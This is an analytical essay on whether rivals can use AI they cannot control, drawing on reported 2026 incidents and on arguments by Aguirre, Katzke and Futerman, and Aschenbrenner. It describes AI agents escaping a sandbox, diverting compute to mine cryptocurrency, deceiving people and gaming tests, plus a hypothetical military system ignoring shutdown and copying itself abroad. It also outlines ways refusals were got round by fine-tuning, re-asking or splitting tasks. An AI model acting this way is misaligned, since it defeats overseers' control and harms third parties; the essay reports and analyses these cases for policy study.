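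Thirty-five seconds is a real improvement on two and a half hours, but the count starts only when somebody decides to act. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI lost nearly all its time before that point, between late May and 19 July. The rules it announced in August allow staff up to 30 minutes to check whether even a severe alert is a false alarm. Agents work fast enough to do a lot in half an hour, so for most kinds of misbehaviour the quality of the monitoring matters more than the speed of the switch.

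### Whether alignment training carries over

Containment limits the damage when a model misbehaves. Alignment training is meant to make misbehaviour rarer, including in situations developers did not anticipate. Whether it does so depends on generalization, which is how far training on some cases changes behaviour in others.

Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models for Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could itself misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero, although advising others is a rather different task from acting well. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. When the researchers instead trained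 the model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not, apparently because it had learned only to handle that kind of test.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging in December. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over to one quite different test, but Lindsey thinks developers cannot count on this.

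The work that followed the summer's incidents fits both findings. Anthropic reported in September that adding more alignment exercises to Claude's training reduced biased reasoning on a new test that the training had not covered. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic never found a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

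A reassuring test result may not cover other kinds of misbehaviour. Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models for signs that they would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, April 2026). By the end of July, their institute was dealing with a different problem, a model that had invented people to deceive a stranger.

### What is known about Chinese developers

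Nearly all of this evidence comes from American companies and one British institute. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of cases in which agents misbehaved, includes 24 from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's own safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. The count mostly reflects which companies publish such cases, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models behave worse than others.

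Chinese developers have published much less comparable information. The most informative exception is *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from a team at Alibaba, published around the turn of 2026. It reports an incident that closely resembles the American cases. During training, a coding agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither. The company's firewall flagged the activity, and the paper concludes that current models are still underdeveloped in safety and controllability.

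China also has at least one detailed safety framework that covers loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published it in July 2025. When the laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it that summer, none crossed the "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. Both countries' models have become far more capable since then.

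In September 2025 a centre within the US Commerce Department reported that, in its tests, agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. The result concerns misuse by an attacker, and the testers worked for a rival government.

None of this shows how the strongest Chinese models behaved in 2026. The thin record might mean that the models are less capable, their developers are more careful, or nobody has looked for incidents or reported them. Anthropic's experience makes the last explanation plausible. The company found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search, and the two victims it had contacted by the end of July had noticed nothing. A Chinese company that had not searched might honestly report no incidents. Beijing likewise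 has to take American companies' accounts largely on trust.

### From these failures to superintelligence

The first step of the argument is about what developers can do, but the incidents often happened with their usual safeguards off. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had really been offline, and that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. This suggests that much of the trouble was carelessness, which companies can correct. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's case, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable.

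Of the five properties on Aguirre's checklist, behavioural boundaries failed in every incident and comprehensibility failed in several. Emergency shutdown worked better. OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents once they understood what was happening, even when OpenAI's automatic switch failed. Anthropic's incidents are weaker evidence about shutdown because the runs had ended before anyone noticed the incidents, though the company found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. The known harm would count as deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues, far below the threshold for bounded loss of control.

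Very little of what developers did in 2026 to control their strongest systems worked reliably, but that does not show that reliable control is impossible. Concluding from these incidents that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable also requires a reason why defences could not keep up, such as the speed and strategic skill that Aguirre expects it to have. The improvements do not show that control will last, either. The malicious code failed because a maintainer could see what was wrong with it, and monitors that read a model's reasoning work only while that reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Neither defence would help much against a system whose plans its overseers could not follow.

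## Whether a rival can use a system that nobody controls

If no developer can steer a superintelligence, a rival government that builds one can't steer it either. A state cannot dominate anyone with a system that ignores its orders, so politicians' common fear that a hostile state will dominate everyone else by building the strongest system first seems misplaced. Aguirre comes close to this conclusion when he calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating.

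The claim is sound for a system that nobody can direct at all. It is much weaker for less capable systems, and for the months or years when people can still direct a system that will later escape their control.

### Why superintelligence might absorb power

A tool gives power to its owner. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that AI will do this less as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, and will eventually take power away from the people who run it. He expects people to lose a direct contest for control. He also expects safeguards to weaken in practice because developers are competing, delegating more work to AI is profitable, and systems may start to spread on their own.

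His most striking argument applies even to a helpful system. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but cannot wait for answers, so they work around the executive and take over more and more decisions without anyone having to rebel. The executive may still sign documents, but most of them will describe what the staff have already done.

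Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". He thinks Aguirre's predictions are getting harder to dismiss, because deployed AI systems now show several of the faults that Aguirre and others warned about years ago.

A president or general in command of a superintelligence would be in the same position as the slow executive. Aguirre concludes that whoever built it first would not control it "for long if at all", and that building it first would only determine who brought an uncontrollable power into the world.

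The words "for long" still allow a lot of harm. Suppose the company makes missiles, and the executive initially told it to arm one side in a war. It might keep doing so long after the executive could no longer redirect it, and the other side would have good reason to worry. The analogy describes an executive who gradually loses authority, which is different from one who never had any.

Aguirre leaves open one route to a superintelligence that people control. Engineers would build it from formally verified systems, which they can prove mathematically will stay within set limits, and would make it more capable only gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. If he is right, a rival that controlled its superintelligence would have had to build it slowly, giving other governments more time to respond.

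### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that a race to superintelligence defeats itself, but they don't assume that control is impossible. Their title refers to the American project that built the atomic bomb, because a commission that advises Congress on China had just recommended a similar programme for AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want to race and work out what those premises imply.

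They argue that racing makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower every other state, including nuclear-armed ones. The winner's AI would have to destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons before anyone caught up. Slow progress would probably not be enough, because rivals would notice it and could build their own systems, steal the research or attack the project early.

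But if a state lost control of a system that could overpower the Chinese or American armed forces, the system could overpower that state too. Nuclear weapons don't pose this danger, because they do nothing until somebody launches them. A military superintelligence would act without waiting for orders, and much of its value to an army would come from doing so.

To be decisive, the new system would have to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI at the time, and any coalition of armies and AI systems that formed against it. One system could get that far ahead only if progress were extremely fast, for example because AI had taken over AI research. Control is hardest in those conditions, because methods that work on one generation of AI may fail on a successor many times more capable, and engineers would have very little time to invent new ones. A race makes this worse by drawing people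 and computers away from research on control.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall. They claim only that it is more likely, and more damaging, if superintelligence would be decisive. Anyone who races to build superintelligence because it would be decisive has to accept that higher risk.

The argument's weakest step is from defeating great powers to defeating the builder. A system able to overthrow its owner wouldn't necessarily do so. An AI might also decide a war through one narrow skill. Software that could only find submerged submarines, for example, could ruin a nuclear deterrent but couldn't seize power at home. The argument therefore covers general systems that act for themselves, the kind Katzke and Futerman have in mind, but not every AI that could win a war.

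The link between decisive advantage and speed is stronger, but Katzke and Futerman concede that a front-runner might pull away gradually. They think this is unlikely because the losing states would intervene and because the benefits of slow progress tend to spread to other countries. If they are wrong, a state could gain a decisive lead slowly enough to have time to work on control.

They also doubt that keeping control would count as winning. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one, which would make a coup much more likely. They make this point about the United States, where the risk of a coup weakens the case for racing to protect democracy. In China, too, the people using the system might be a small faction rather than the state that rivals thought they were dealing with.

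One of their examples suggests that fear of a rival can be justified. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it, so that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. The example treats these two outcomes as equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the superintelligence, because the risk from building is lower than the risk from holding back.

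Whether China could control its system makes no difference to that decision. The Americans have as much reason to fear an uncontrollable Chinese superintelligence as an obedient one, so they fear China building one at all. Katzke and Futerman think the solution is for each state to hold back if the other does, which both would prefer to a race.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, shares most of these assumptions but recommends the opposite policy. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear weapons. He compares this advantage to the one an American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war,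 losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligent researchers could make decades of military progress so quickly that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive.

Aschenbrenner also expects the fast period to be dangerous, which is why he wants a lead. Developers may need to stop for six months to check that they can trust their systems, or to devote a large share of their compute to alignment. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would rush on for fear of being overtaken. Aschenbrenner calls this use of time "cashing in" part of the lead. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of AI. He thinks a treaty signed earlier would collapse, because a secret sprint of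 a few months could be enough to win.

He is more hopeful than Aguirre about control itself. In *Superalignment*, from the same series, he calls it a solvable problem. Developers train current models partly by having people rate their answers, and he accepts that this will fail once people cannot judge the work. For example, nobody could check a million lines of code in a programming language the AI had just invented. He expects developers to "muddle through" by first aligning systems only somewhat smarter than people. AI critics would point human checkers to suspicious lines, and good behaviour learned on easy tasks might carry over to hard ones. Those systems would then do the research needed to align their successors. In an experiment he helped run, a small model supervised a larger one, and the larger model performed somewhat better than its supervisor.

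There is a serious case for staying ahead of a rival even if the rival would lose control of its AI. If a careless project in another country could endanger everyone, a government has good reason to want a lead so large that nobody in that country feels a need to rush. A country with a lead can choose to slow down, whereas slowing down from behind would not slow anyone else.

But somebody has to use the lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 show that a developer will accept some delay after a scare, but they totaled about 25 days, and Aschenbrenner had six months in mind.

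The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even the model weights. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival will keep up if its spies can get in, and may attack if they can't and it sees itself losing.

No one knows how much time the work would take, either. Two years would be enough if the problem needs 18 months, but of little use if it needs 20 years. Some later evidence is discouraging. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on good behaviour carrying over from easy cases to hard ones, and Anthropic's interpretability team finds that it often does not. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of how his forecasts turned out, Dubach also judges that research on deceptive AI has weakened the case for his optimism.

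Beijing could also make the same case for a lead of its own, and both countries can't be two years ahead.

### If operators keep control

Many people who work on AI don't expect to lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would be seeking power for itself by 2043. That figure is alarming, but most of the researchers thought this less likely than not. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the common view that everything depends on solving alignment, arguing that rapid progress would bring many other problems even if developers solved it.

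If control does hold, the fear of a rival is fully justified, and an aligned system may make a hostile regime stronger. The best replies question how long control would last. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success with AGI would make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people treat deterrence as permanent. They add that an aligned system might not stay aligned if it had to compete with powerful misaligned ones. These arguments don't show that control will fail, but they do show that a working off switch and a good first year would be poor evidence that a rival had lasting control.

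AI could also decide the contest between states before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that if AI can do most work, a country's economic power will depend largely on how much AI it can run, much as it depends on its workforce today, even if no country gains full dominance.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the gains from AGI would come from spreading it through an economy rather than from building it first. Other states could spread it through their own economies, much as countries that industrialised later kept up with the early ones. Rendall and colleagues also mention sceptics who point out that even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

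These replies address the fear of total defeat. They do little to reassure a government that fears losing an island, a border province or the secrecy of its communications, since a state can harm its neighbour without being able to overpower everybody. The claim that a rival couldn't use AI is wrong for systems that could do this more limited harm, because they mostly do what their operators want.

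An operator with few scruples also needs less control over an AI system than a careful one does. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a serious failure for the developers, but a spy agency that wanted break-ins and didn't much mind whose computers the agents broke into might have been satisfied with them.

### Use before control fails

Some uses require hardly any control. An arsonist uses a fire without being able to direct it, and a desperate government might similarly release an AI system it could not control, or threaten to. The threat would work only on people who believed the government was willing to suffer the damage too, so this is a poor strategy for the United States or China. It is less clearly a poor strategy for a regime that expects to fall anyway.

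More often, a government would direct a system fairly well for a time and then lose control of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that imperfectly controlled agents are probably easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and that competition may make them attractive to use anyway. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that governments and companies may gradually hand over control to become more efficient and competitive. Aschenbrenner, though optimistic, thinks that superintelligences might at some point cut people out, "whether suddenly or gradually", if nobody has solved how to align them.

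Suppose a defence ministry runs such a system for nine months. The system designs better drones and finds weaknesses in a neighbour's electricity grid, and in the sixth month the ministry uses both in a short war. The system performs so well that commanders stop checking its plans. In the tenth month it ignores an order to shut down, and the ministry discovers copies running on computers abroad. The neighbour is harmed first by the ministry's use of the system and then, along with everyone else, by the loss of control. The victory also contributed to the loss of control, because it led commanders to rely on the system.

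*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which looks for historical parallels to the risks of AI, observes that a more capable newcomer usually rearranges things to suit itself in ways the weaker side cannot undo. The weaker side can still use the newcomer against a rival before that happens, as a British example shows. According to the eighth-century monk Bede, King Vortigern invited Saxon warriors to Britain to fight raiders from the north. They beat the raiders, sent home for reinforcements and then turned on the Britons. Historians doubt many of the details, but in Bede's account the raiders had good reason to fear the Saxons, even though Vortigern soon lost control of them.

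A rival's mistaken belief that it has control can be dangerous too, because leaders decide whether to go to war based on what they think their weapons will do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its abilities are often wrong, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win. A general who trusts an AI that is about to fail may start a war that a better-informed general would have avoided.

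### When loss of control becomes the larger fear

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the two fears trade off. Suppose a rival has built a powerful system and will keep control of it with probability p. Your country suffers 1 unit of harm from the rival's use of the system if the rival keeps control, and 5 units if the rival loses control. The expected harm is then p + 5(1 − p).

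| Chance that the rival keeps control | Expected harm from its use | Expected harm from loss of control | Total | Share due to the rival's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 79% |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 53% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 17% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 2% |

The two harms are equal when p is five in six, or about 83 per cent. Below that, loss of control is the larger worry, even though the rival may still be much more likely to keep control than to lose it. So a rival's use can stop being the main concern long before control becomes impossible. There is still reason to fear it, however. At 50 per cent, the harm from the rival's use is still 0.5, more than half of what it was at 85 per cent, and its share of the total has shrunk mostly because the harm from loss of control has grown.

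The crossing point depends heavily on how much worse loss of control would be than the rival's use. If it would be 20 times as bad, the crossing point rises to about 95 per cent. If the two are equally bad, as in Katzke and Futerman's example, it falls to 50 per cent, and the total is 1 whatever the value of p. An official who took the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" literally would rate the rival's victory as the worse outcome, and might still fear it most even when the rival would probably lose control.

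The formula also treats the harms as alternatives, although both can happen. If a rival does 0.5 units of harm with the system before losing control of it, the total at p = 0.5 rises from 3 to 3.25, and the share due to the rival's use rises from 17 to 23 per cent. The crossing point moves only from 83 to 82 per cent, so the extra harm changes which fear is greater only in close cases.

The value of p also depends on the system. It may be close to 1 for an obedient surveillance model, while Aguirre would put it near 0 for a superintelligence. An official can therefore reasonably fear both that a rival will use the AI it has now and that it will lose control of the AI it may build later.

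Two governments can also differ in how likely they think the other is to keep control of its AI. Suppose an official in Washington gives Chinese engineers a 95 per cent chance of keeping control, while an official in Beijing who has read about the summer of 2026 gives American engineers 50 per cent. Even if they agree on the formula and on how bad each outcome would be, the official in Washington will mainly fear what China does with its AI, while the official in Beijing will mainly fear what American AI does by itself.

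## How powerful models reach other governments

The argument's third step is that advanced AI will spread to other countries, or that they will build their own. Both have already happened, but what a government can do with its AI depends on how the government got it. A ministry that holds a model's weights can keep using the model whatever its maker does, but one that relies on a paid account can lose access overnight.

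Most of the known cases involve companies, but they are still relevant because a government can usually buy, borrow or demand what its own companies have.

### Building a model at home

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, whereas the American contest for the strongest model is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the Chinese companies, DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) came out of Tsinghua University, and Meituan is a food delivery company. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026, and by the end of that month the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter.

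Heavy use doesn't prove that a model is highly capable, since many customers choose one because it is cheap. But LongCat shows that a Chinese company can train a useful large model without hardware from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

A country that builds its own models has no foreign supplier who can cut it off. Outsiders can only make the work harder, mainly by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment. Gul argues that China would remain among the leading countries in AI even if one or two of its companies stumbled badly. The number of Chinese projects also makes them hard for a foreign government to monitor. The Chinese government has fewer American companies to monitor, but it has hardly more power to stop them than foreign governments have to stop Chinese ones.

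### Downloading open weights

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because demand had overwhelmed its computers.

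On 27 July Moonshot published all 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price, so the shortage of computers in Beijing no longer limited anyone else's use of the model.

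Moonshot could take down its download page, but it couldn't delete the copies people already have. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British institute AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair the safeguards in existing copies or withdraw the model. AISI also sees benefits for users, who can keep their data private and rely on a model that no supplier can change or discontinue. Both the benefits and the danger come from the developer's lack of control over the copies, so a developer can't offer the benefits without creating the danger.

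Moonshot still has some legal control through K3's licence. Willison quotes a clause that requires any business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large cloud company will probably sign one, but an intelligence agency has no reason to.

A developer's safeguards are weak once it publishes a model's weights, because most of a closed model's protection sits outside the model. The company filters requests and answers, looks for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. These protections don't carry over to the published weights. The model keeps only its trained refusals, which are stored in the same weights as everything else it learned, so further training can weaken or remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to Z.ai's newest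 open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

Often that effort is unnecessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the UK's AISI just asked again. AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks.

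A developer can still choose when to publish a model's weights. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It used the time to test the model with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. The two companies can keep that rule in force.

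Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model inferred the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

Criminals already use open models. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks, and the House committee, citing public reports, says they used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems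 can fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, considers Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

### Copying through distillation

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Companies routinely do it to their own large models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, which means training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than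 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillation requests among those of ordinary customers.

Most of the questions targeted Claude's strengths, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which teaches a model more than the answer alone. It also had Claude grade answers so the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

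Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records, in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. It has better evidence of who did the copying than of how much the copying helped. It claims that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it doesn't compare a model trained with Claude's answers to one trained without them. The claim is also convenient for Anthropic, which supports export controls and can use it to answer critics who take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work.

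Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the US government has also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American capabilities, and China has replied that the United States wants to monopolize the industry.

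A model trained by distillation learns from the original model's outputs. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the best American models. If so, the likely reason is that American companies block many requests for working attacks, which would leave few good examples to train on.

Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, looking for thousands of similar questions from linked accounts, and hiding the model's reasoning. They can't prevent it entirely, because any answer useful enough to sell can also be used to train another model. Anthropic warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Claude's answers also don't include the monitors and shutdown systems that surround it, so a copier would have to build its own.

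### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights would give the thief much more than distillation does, though American politicians often call distillation theft too. The thief would have an exact copy at once, including abilities the maker never offered to customers, and could run it without the maker's filters.

The best-known cases so far fall short of a government stealing a powerful model's weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's designs, but did not reach the computers that held its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them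 with approved researchers. LLaMA was not one of the strongest models of its time, and the leak did not require espionage.

Large models are easier to protect because they take longer to copy. A model the size of K3 would take about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the maker limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about two weeks, which leaves more time for someone to notice. Companies can also let fewer employees reach the weights and store them in encrypted form. But a patient insider can defeat many of these precautions, and the summer's incidents cast doubt on the rest. OpenAI's own test agents got into its research systems, and a skilled foreign intelligence service might do the same.

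A successful theft may also go undetected. The developer would then still believe it controlled access, and its government might count on a lead that no longer existed.

### Accounts and rented computers

A government can use a foreign model without possessing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access from China, but the resellers who sold access to the distillers could also sell it to a government ministry.

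In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on foreign organisations. The group chose about 30 targets and got into a few of them. It told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security firm and divided the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People made the main decisions, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, a figure that *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeats.

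The spies' control of Claude was imperfect, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. But their control was good enough for their purpose, and this was misuse rather than loss of control. Anthropic was able to notice the activity, close the accounts and warn the victims because Claude was running on computers it could monitor. If the spies had downloaded an open-weight model of equal ability, Anthropic could not have detected the activity or cut off their access.

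Renting computers gives a customer more control than an account with an AI company, but less than owning the hardware. A customer can rent chips in another country and use them to run an open-weight model or train a new one. The provider can switch the machines off and knows who pays the bill, but may not know what the customer is running or for whom.

### How far behind the other models are

Testers measure the gap by giving models the same tasks, finding the older leading model whose score the newer one matches, and counting the months between their releases. For example, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American testers at CAISI, found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the gap was four months.

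Some studies compare Chinese models with American ones, and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The results are similar because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

| Measured by | Models compared with the leaders | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
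| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2026 | Best Chinese models | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch's general figures come from an index that combines many tests into one score. AISI measured hacking with 70 short tasks, on which each model had five attempts, and with simulated networks. One network, called "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has no defenders, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-protected company.

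The House committee argues that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in critical areas, above all hacking. An American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch reports a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can catch up at building attacks while still trailing on a broader set of hacking tests.

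A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In July the best American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" on average, and K3 completed 17. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, the best models took full control of the program about 20 times, and K3 never did. The comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the strongest systems in each country may be larger or smaller than it appears in the table.

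Even the longest recent figure is much shorter than the one-to-three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought would be decisive. A government that could keep a new ability from its rivals for only six months could use the time to repair vulnerable software, but it would have little time for a long pause to work on alignment.

### Chinese models in American companies

American officials usually discuss the spread of American AI capabilities to China. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees described movement from China to the United States. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry began in April and examined the origins of the Chinese models in American products and whether the developers of those models had distilled American ones.

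The chairmen's three examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread.

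The chairmen compare this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They fear that a model's Chinese training will shape how it handles information in ways that ordinary tests may miss. They also think Beijing wants foreign companies to depend on Chinese AI, and they quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

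The comparison with Huawei fits some of these worries better than others. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the chairmen agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Neither Alibaba nor Beijing can switch off those copies, just as no developer can recall a published model. Hidden faults in the weights would be harder to rule out. American companies could also become more dependent if they came to need each new version, which the developers could charge for or Beijing could withhold from foreign users. The chairmen say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

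*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, which are useful but hardly vital to national defence. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others more easily. This is some dependence on Chinese models, but it would give Beijing little leverage in a crisis.

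The chairmen want the United States to produce competitive open-weight models and to find out where Chinese ones are running. In August, when the inquiry reached DoorDash, Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who called it politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies. They have a point about cost, since the companies chose the models largely for their price. The chairmen also found that American firms were helping to supply data for training Chinese models, so the two industries depend on each other more than either government readily admits.

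### Middle powers and isolated regimes

A country needs far less hardware to run a powerful model than to train one. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a government would need at least 20 of them to hold K3's weights, and some more to run the model at a useful speed. That hardware would cost roughly a million dollars. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3. Stored in the same compact form, they would fit on three H100s.

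In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Even a government that could get no data-centre chips could therefore use a few gaming computers to run models roughly as good as those the best American company had offered a year before, at least on general tests.

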